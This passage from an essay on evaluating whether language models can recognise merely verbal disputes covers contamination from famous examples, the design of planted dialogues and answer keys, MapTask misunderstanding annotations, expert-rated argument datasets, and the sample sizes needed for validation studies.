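More generally, let r be the share of famous items for which the model answers "verbal" from memory without considering the details, and let a be its accuracy when it does consider them. Its expected accuracy is

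famous and verbal: r + (1 − r)a

famous and substantive: (1 − r)a

The difference between these is r, provided that the model recognises verbal and substantive disputes equally well when it reads them. If the model is biased towards answering "verbal" whatever the dispute, we can correct for this by subtracting the corresponding difference for the unknown plots. The table shows what four imaginary models would score.

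| Model | Famous, verbal | Famous, substantive | Unknown, verbal | Unknown, substantive | Average | Effect of fame (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every dispute | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Answers half the famous items from memory | 95% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50 |
| Answers all the famous items from memory | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 100 |
| Always answers "verbal" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

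The last two models score the same on the famous items and differ only on the unfamiliar ones. Familiarity could also lower a model's score, because a model that had learned to expect trick versions of famous examples might call even the ordinary falling tree dispute substantive.

The mill differs from the falling tree in more than fame, so a low score on one might just mean that that case is harder. A closer match, like the new stories that Malek and colleagues wrote, would be a dispute about whether a locked cellar full of ripe cheese smells. One person says yes, because molecules from the cheese fill the air, and the other says no, because nobody is there to smell them. In the substantive version, both people use "smells" to mean that the molecules are in the air, but they disagree about whether somebody sealed the cheese in airtight jars. The risk is that a model may recognise the cellar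 as a version of the falling tree.

The famous items should also include some that are known to be substantive. Otherwise, a model could learn that an altered famous example is always substantive. Chalmers's Simpson example would work, since a model might label it from memory too. In the altered version, two people could agree about what Simpson did, but one of them would use "murderer" only for someone convicted of murder.

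Few verbal disputes are famous, so a test of this kind would be small. With ten famous substantive items, it would easily detect a model that got them all wrong. But if a model got seven of those ten right and nine of ten unfamiliar ones, the difference could well be due to chance. Writing ten versions of the falling tree wouldn't help much, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

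### Published diagnoses contaminate real disputes too

If a test used real philosophical arguments instead of the squirrel, a model could still have read diagnoses of those disputes as verbal, just as it could have read James's remarks about the squirrel. Chalmers says that "almost every philosophical dispute has been diagnosed as verbal at some point", and many of those diagnoses are in books and articles.

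Suppose an examiner asks whether Smart and Pereboom have a merely verbal dispute about free will, and bases the answer key on Chalmers's footnote about them. A model that has memorised the footnote will get full marks without comparing anything Smart and Pereboom wrote.

Memory may also bias a model towards one answer. If almost every philosophical dispute has been called verbal by somebody, a model that repeats such verdicts will answer "verbal" almost every time, even if wholly verbal disputes are rare. For the dispute over whether tables exist, its training data may include both Hirsch's diagnosis that the dispute is verbal and Sider's reply. Its answer could then depend on which view appears more often in that data, or on how the examiner worded the question.

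A model can fairly use some of what it remembers about a philosopher. A human expert reading van Inwagen on free will would use their knowledge of his earlier work to understand "could have done otherwise", and a model should be able to do the same. The advantage is unfair when the model repeats somebody else's diagnosis from memory as if it had reached it by reading him. A score alone doesn't show which way the model used its memory.

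An examiner can get some evidence by asking a model for each diagnosis twice, first with only the philosophers' names and the topic, and then with the relevant passages. If the model gets 75% right from the names and 80% with the passages, the passages add only 5 percentage points. The model might have reached 75% by knowing the philosophers' views or remembering published verdicts, but not by reading the passages well, since it hadn't yet been given them.

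The two-by-two design offers another check, because free will is also a famous example. In one version of Clara and Ivan's dispute, no disagreement remains once they ban all four contested expressions. In another, they still disagree about whether the thief's suffering would be good. Only the first dispute is wholly verbal, so a model that gives every argument about free will the same diagnosis must get one of them wrong.

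But Clara and Ivan are invented. Changing a real dispute so that a model can't rely on a published diagnosis turns it into a planted one. A recent exchange between real philosophers that nobody has diagnosed would avoid this, but it would have no answer key.

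## How can planted disputes be made more realistic, and their realism checked?

A test author can make the mill dispute more like a real one by changing one feature at a time. Each change makes the item harder, but also leaves the author less sure that the answer key is right.

### Planting in two linked words

Suppose Ines wants the village newsletter to say that the mill is "in regular production", and Rolf objects. As before, water has driven the stones every Saturday since April, and the mill has sold nothing. The author now gives each of them two private definitions.

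| Word | Ines's meaning | Rolf's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Grinding grain by water power | Making flour for sale |
| Regular | Every week | Every weekday |

If Rolf adopted only Ines's meaning of "production", he would still reject the sentence, because the stones turn only on Saturdays. If he adopted only her meaning of "regular", he would reject it because there is no flour for sale. He would have to adopt both of her meanings to agree with her, but she would reject the sentence if she adopted either of his.

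A model that deals with one word at a time might ban "production" and find that Ines and Rolf still argue about whether the mill grinds "regularly". They both know that it grinds on Saturdays, so this dispute is also about a word, though it sounds like one about the mill. If the model reports it as the residual disagreement, it has made a mistake that the original item could not have revealed.

The drawback is that the dialogue has to convey four definitions instead of two, and the author has to work out what follows from every combination of them.

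### Adding a disagreement about the facts

Suppose Rolf also believes that a hidden electric motor turns the stones. He would reject the sentence even if he adopted both of Ines's definitions, but the dispute would end if Ines adopted either of his. The dispute is therefore partly verbal on both Chalmers's account and Kocurek's. If Ines also believed that a bakery bought flour every weekday, the dispute would be labelled differently on the two accounts, so the author should leave the bakery out.

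This change also removes an irrelevant cue, since an argument about the motor no longer appears only in the foil.

But the right answer now depends on the words "by water power" in Ines's private definition. If she meant grinding by any means, the motor would not affect whether the sentence was true in her sense. The dispute would then be wholly verbal, and the argument about the motor would be irrelevant.

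### Keeping definitions out of the dialogue

In the original dialogue, Rolf's first reason nearly gives away his definition. People often reveal what they mean by a word less directly, through the other things they apply it to. In the harder version, Rolf says that the mill at Thornby is in regular production. The mill runs on an electric motor and sells flour to two bakeries from Monday to Friday. Ines says it hasn't produced anything since its wheel was removed.

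A reader can infer that Ines requires water power and Rolf doesn't. But Rolf's remark about Thornby fits two readings, one on which he cares about sales and one on which he cares only about grinding every weekday. To show that he cares about sales, the author has to add another mill, such as one at Aske that grinds every weekday for school parties but gives the flour away, and have Rolf dismiss it as an exhibit. The author also has to show what each of them means by "regular". For example, Ines could call the Thursday bus a regular service, and Rolf could reply that one bus a week isn't regular.

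The text now has to convey four definitions and Rolf's belief about the motor. If readers have an independent 95% chance of understanding each of the five as the author intended, they will understand all five only about 77% of the time. To find misunderstandings, the author can show people the dialogue and ask how Ines and Rolf would each describe several new mills.

Keeping only the items that everybody solves would remove the hardest ones, which probably most resemble long-running disputes. Using two groups of readers avoids this problem. One group reads only the dialogue, and the other also learns that "regular" and "production" are the suspect words. If the second group can work out the meanings and the first mostly cannot, the evidence is in the text but hard to notice, so the item is worth keeping. If neither group can, the author should rewrite it.

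### A key with separate parts

This item needs an answer key with two separately scored parts, not a single word. For the verbal part, the model should identify which expressions Ines and Rolf understand differently and what each person means by them. For the substantive part, it should identify what they would still disagree about without those expressions. An answer that explains "regular production" but omits the motor gets full marks for the verbal part and none for the substantive part.

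Asking what percentage of the dispute is verbal would be worse, because nothing determines whether the motor accounts for 30% of it or 50%. Numerical ratings can also reward hedging, as *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* points out. Suppose the key rates every dispute 0 or 1, and a model picks the right rating 80% of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but falls to 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, although it knows no more about the disputes.

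Separate answers still require judgement from the grader. By "regular production" Rolf means making flour for sale every weekday. A model might attribute all of that to the word "production" without misunderstanding him. The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* had a similar difficulty. They scored how central a criticism's target was to a position and how strongly the criticism refuted it, but they often could not tell a central but weak criticism from a peripheral but strong one, so they compared only the product of the two scores. A grader can likewise mark the model's account of the whole phrase and ignore how it divides the meaning between the two words.

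### Real people with different maps

Even in the harder version, the author writes everything Ines and Rolf say. In a hybrid design, researchers plant the difference in the information they give to real people, then let them talk.

The HCRC Map Task, published in 1991, works this way. Two people have similar maps, but neither can see the other's. The giver has a route marked on their map and describes it so that the follower can draw it. There are 16 pairs of maps and 128 dialogues. About half of the 267 landmarks differ between the maps. Some appear on only one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

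The original annotation identified landmarks by name, so it treated two parked vans as one landmark and treated "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" as two. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, instead recorded which landmark the speaker meant by each expression and which one the listener took it to be. They also recorded the answers to five yes-or-no questions:

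1. Is the speaker only asking or saying whether a landmark exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the listener's response show how they took the expression?
3. Did the listener take it in without asking for a repetition or clarification?
4. Did the listener link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine it?

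GPT-5 annotated 13,077 expressions by this scheme. It classified 924 of them (7.07%) as misunderstood, meaning that the two people had different landmarks in mind. But in many of these cases the maps had different names for the same thing, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel", and the speakers usually worked this out quickly. When Li and colleagues counted such pairs as one landmark, the number of misunderstandings fell by about three quarters, to 239 (1.82%).

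| How the maps differ | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark appears twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |
| The landmark is on only one map | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| The landmark has two names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| No difference | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |

When one person follows another's directions on a different map, they usually notice if a landmark is missing, because the follower can say "I don't have that." A duplicated landmark is harder to notice because each person can find something on their own map that fits the description. Likewise, anyone planting a difference in meaning should choose two meanings that both seem to fit most of what the other person says.

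A misunderstanding can change during a dialogue even if the speakers' maps don't. In one dialogue, the giver's map has two vast meadows, and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one, and the follower thinks of the upper one. The giver then goes along with the follower's description of where it is, so for a while both mean the upper meadow. Later the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower can't place it. An answer key with one fixed meaning for each speaker would be wrong for part of this conversation.

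The counts are uncertain. One person checked GPT-5's answers to the five questions for 504 expressions and found at least one wrong answer for 5.6% of them. That is three times the rate of misunderstanding that the annotation was meant to measure. In most of its mistakes on the fourth question, GPT-5 failed to see that the listener had settled on a landmark, which could hide a misunderstanding. In another dialogue, GPT-5 missed that the giver had mistaken the finish for the start, although the confusion lasted for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues think it missed this partly because it could see both maps. Test authors have the same problem when they judge whether a dialogue makes its characters' meanings clear, because they already know the definitions.

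MapTask misunderstandings are also about *which* thing a speaker means, a type that was rare in the real meetings Liu, Luo and colleagues studied. To plant a difference over a word's meaning, a researcher could give two people different examples of mills described as "in production". One person would read about mills that are all driven by water and don't sell flour. The other would read about mills that all sell flour, some using motors. They would then have to agree whether a new mill belongs on a list of mills in production. To add a residual disagreement, the researcher could tell only one of them that the new mill has a motor.

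In this design the researcher knows what each participant read but not what they concluded from it, since people also bring their own ideas of what "production" means. Each participant should therefore classify a dozen other mills alone, before and after the conversation. Many pairs will clear up the difference within a minute, so the design could need many participants to produce a few lasting disputes. MapTask produced fewer than two misunderstood expressions per dialogue. The researcher could forbid participants to explain what they mean, but that would bring back the artificiality the design is meant to avoid.

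### Experts as judges of real disputes

Unplanned disputes come without briefing sheets, so somebody has to judge them. The Conceptual Reasoning Index shows how to score models on questions that have no agreed answers. Its largest component, with 60% of the weight, is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). LMCA contains arguments against short texts that each defend a position. Experts rated each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including correctness, clarity and overall quality. There are 2,140 sets of ratings, with some arguments rated by more than one expert. Researchers have to request access to the data, which should help keep it out of models' training data.

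*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which describes an earlier and smaller version of LMCA, includes a text claiming to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critic objects that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree about both objections without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

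Epoch AI, which publishes LMCA results, defines a model's score as 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. The experts' ratings are noisy, so the estimated ceiling is about 85. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on the whole index had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, so Claude Opus 5's top score of 73.6 will soon be out of date.

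LMCA does not test whether a model can recognise a verbal dispute, even where its material seems to contain one. One text says that lack of money does not reduce freedom, because only interference by other people does. The critic replies that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than one whose legs were removed by the government. The text and the critic may mean different things by "freedom", but raters scored only how well the reply worked. Their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed considerably after discussing it.

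The set also rests largely on one person's judgement, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses part of LMCA to test other models and likewise scores them against a single reference rater. Some evidence suggests that other experts would give similar ratings. In the earlier version, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 arguments differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted scale, while GPT-5's, the best of any model at the time, differed by 0.208. But Cooper and Oesterheld work on the same project, and philosophers from rival schools might agree less.

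To adapt this method to verbal disputes, researchers could show experts a real exchange, enough background to understand it, and several proposed diagnoses. One diagnosis might be that the dispute is wholly verbal because the parties mean different things by "ability", and another that they disagree about moral responsibility. The experts would rate how well the texts support each diagnosis, working independently at first, as the LMCA raters did. They should then discuss large differences but keep the original ratings. If they still disagree, researchers should record the split in the key.

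The style of a proposed diagnosis must not reveal its quality. In LMCA, arguments written by models are disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of very weak arguments written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people. After training on the expert ratings, it gave none of them such high scores. The trained model still did better than the untrained one when the researchers reworded the arguments, so it had not just memorised the wording. Rewriting planted and natural disputes in the same style would be a similar safeguard.

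### How many models would a decisive study need?

Researchers could test whether planted disputes measure the right skill by comparing them with natural disputes that experts have judged. They would give many models both sets, with the same instructions and similar amounts of text, and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The natural set would need both verbal and substantive disputes, and few famous ones unless the study varied fame separately, as in the two-by-two design.

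Suppose ten models take both tests and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. That sounds convincing, but ten models are too few. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.10

The standard error of *z* for *n* models is 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 here. The interval for *z* is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or about 0.36 to 1.84. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.34 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly weak to almost perfect.

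General ability is a further problem, because a newer and larger model will probably do better on both tests, just as it will on tests of chemistry. If *g* is the correlation of each test with general ability, and is the same for both, the correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(r − g²) / (1 − g²)

If *g* is 0.85, a correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.28. The standard error is now 1/√(n − 4) because the calculation involves a third variable.

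| Models tested | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 | 95% interval for the remaining 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | −0.47 to 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | −0.10 to 0.59 |
| 60 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.02 to 0.50 |

Excluding zero in this example would take about 51 models. That is feasible, since *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* ranks more than 40. But models from one company often share training data and methods, so 60 models may provide much less information than 60 independent ones.

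LMCA scores would be a useful second control. Planted scores might predict natural ones only because both reflect skill at judging philosophical arguments. LMCA already measures that skill, so in that case there would be little reason to write planted disputes.

The study should also compare the simple mill items, which use "working", with the harder ones, which use "regular production". The extra difficulty is worth the loss of certainty only if scores on the harder items better predict scores on real disputes. The researchers should report accuracy on each set as well as the correlation because, as with ImageNet, scores can fall without changing which models do best.

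### Telling the disputants

Experts can share a mistaken reading of a dispute, so researchers could also check the experts' diagnosis with the disputants. Chalmers says that once the parties resolve the issue about language, a verbal dispute evaporates, "or at least should evaporate". Researchers could tell two living disputants what each apparently means by the disputed word, and check that each can predict how the other would apply it to new cases. They could then ask each disputant separately whether the two still disagree, and about what.

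Some disputes would end just because somebody intervened, even if the diagnosis were wrong. A control group should therefore receive an equally polite and detailed diagnosis that blames the wrong word. If 60% of disputes end after the correct diagnosis and 45% after the incorrect one, only 15 percentage points are due to the diagnosis being correct.

A dispute can persist even after it has been correctly diagnosed as verbal. Ines and Rolf may understand each other and keep arguing about "working mills" because the county's money depends on the label. Other people have defended a view in print for twenty years and don't want to hear that the dispute was only about words. Chalmers therefore asks whether the parties would agree if they were *reasonable*, and an experiment can't guarantee that they are.

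In a small real example, a group of LMCA raters spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings of 52 arguments. Different readings of the texts were among the most common causes of large initial differences. Discussion reduced most of the large differences to no more than 0.3, but three remained large. One of these was over how to read a text, and the raters still found each other's readings implausible even though they knew exactly where they differed.

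A dispute can also end for reasons that don't show it was verbal. Chalmers notes that agreeing on a meaning might put people in a cooperative mood, and that they might then agree about a substantive question for that reason alone. The disputants may also be tired, or one may defer to the other's reputation. Ines may also accept Rolf's definition of "production", so that both say the mill isn't in production and neither looks for the motor. To catch this, the researchers should ask each of them about the motor directly. The LMCA raters had instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed, and disputants should have similar instructions.

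The researchers should also ask again a few weeks later. The climate scientists and economists who learned each other's meanings of "risk" forgot the difference within two hours, so a dispute that has ended may resume within days.
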